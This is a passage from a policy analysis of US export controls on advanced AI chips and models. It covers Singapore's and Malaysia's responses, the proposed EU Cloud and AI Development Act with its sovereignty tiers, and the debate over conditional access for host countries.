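Singapore's government responded through a spokesperson, who called the country a "trusted international business hub" that does not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws, as Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. According to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026), the Singapore and US governments agreed within days to work on continued "trusted access" to advanced American technology. This might eventually make licensing easier for vetted Singapore companies.

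Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Department of Justice and FBI did little to help with its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the server maker Supermicro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

Malaysia told its data centers to comply with US AI chip rules. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would inform all 117 approved data center projects once the requirements were clear. He also said Malaysia had not received evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, the trade ministry went beyond the Entity List restrictions and directed that operators not host, lease space to or provide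 services to any of the seven listed companies.

Malaysia's government has a lot of investment to protect. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the country's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion). A property consultant in Johor said that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. One anonymous source, a former manager of a Malaysian data center project, guessed that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never materialize. The same source said that operators may have reserved electricity before they had the demand, so some of this capacity might not have materialized even without the export controls.

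On December 1, Johari asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He said Malaysia lacked the customer records needed to enforce the controls, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable because Malaysia's permit system covers chips leaving the country, and inspectors also need to know what arrived. American suppliers and BIS should have at least some of that information.

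The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He said it would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). The November rule mainly concerns chips entering data centers, so Anwar seems to have been describing a separate condition in the negotiations. His answer doesn't settle whether Malaysia would restrict rentals by Chinese companies.

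### European plans for independent computing

The European Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic. The Commission then used the order to argue for the same policy. Its spokesperson called the order "a further illustration" of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

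The American companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. Propp (2026) explains in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that the European Commission worries about US access to European data and about a "kill switch", meaning a US measure that stops a service. Concern about a kill switch grew after the United States sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in 2025, which cut them off from American payment and shopping services.

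The act would set four levels of assurance for cloud services that public authorities buy. The table's last column shows how a US export order could still affect a provider at each level.

| Level | Main requirement | Estimated share of public data contracts | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU entity, which may have a US parent, hosts the data in the EU | About 70% | A US order could stop the service |
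| 2 | Foreign governments can't access the data or shut off the service | About 20% | New chips and updates |
| 3 | No foreign control of the provider | Less than 10% | New chips and updates |
| 4 | No foreign control of components and products | About 1% | Little, if any provider can qualify |

A European-owned cloud company that runs on Nvidia chips could apparently reach level 3 and still be unable to replace them after an export-control order. Level 4 addresses this, but a provider that needs advanced AI chips may find none that qualify. Authorities could also make exceptions where no adequate alternative exists.

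Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) notes that the proposed act includes an "open source first" principle for procurement. This could reduce exposure to an export order, because published software generally falls outside the EAR and European engineers can maintain it.

The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years (Wilson Sonsini, *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud*, 2026). An EU envoy said Europe has only 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). If most of the new data centers use American chips, Europe will have more locally owned computing but will also need more replacement chips from the United States.

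Austria responded to the June order by urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Putting the company's servers in Vienna would not be enough, because a US company must obey a US order wherever its servers are. A European company with its own copy of the model weights would be less exposed, but Anthropic would have to agree to give up control of that copy, and BIS could require a license for the transfer.

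European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to build rival AI models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment in models and chip design, comparable to the creation of the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Center that Europe could not build models to rival Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centers and backed by credible trade threats. His approach seems more realistic for the next few years. It could also work for chips, since the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every leading chip factory needs. But carrying out such a threat would hurt Europe too, and building alternatives would make the threat more believable.

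### Penalties for host countries and the value of conditional access

Governments that do little about diversion also face US pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the November rule. The bureau could restrict imports from them, require new licenses for advanced chips shipped to them or downgrade their status in the US export-control system.

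Some of these penalties could hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI. Import restrictions could reach Malaysia's ordinary electronics exports, for example, and a lower status could remove license exceptions that manufacturers use for routine supplies. BIS may see this as an advantage, since it gives the whole government a reason to police a few data centers. But BIS could mistake a lack of information for tolerance, treating a government that asked for importers' names and did not receive them like one that ignored evidence of smuggling.

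The US argues that access is available to partners that protect the technology. The Gulf licenses and the case-by-case review that BIS offers the five countries are evidence for this. Any supplier of sensitive technology would want the power to stop deliveries to a country that passed it on to a rival. A promise of permanent access would also remove much of a host government's reason to enforce the rules.

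Host countries reply that they can't plan around access that may disappear. A data center takes years to pay for itself, but the November rule took effect three days after its release. Good relations with the US did not protect Singapore, which joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on secure technology supply chains, in December 2025 and was one of the five countries less than a year later. The June order cut off European users without any allegation that they had misused the models. The European Commission responded that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners".

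The host countries have the stronger argument about how the United States has used its controls, but not about whether it should set conditions at all. A condition gives a partner a reason to cooperate only if the partner can tell what it has to do. The Gulf companies at least have licenses with terms they can read. Malaysia and Singapore could plan better if BIS published as much of its diversion evidence as it safely can and said what would get them off the list. They can ask for both during the comment period on the November rule.
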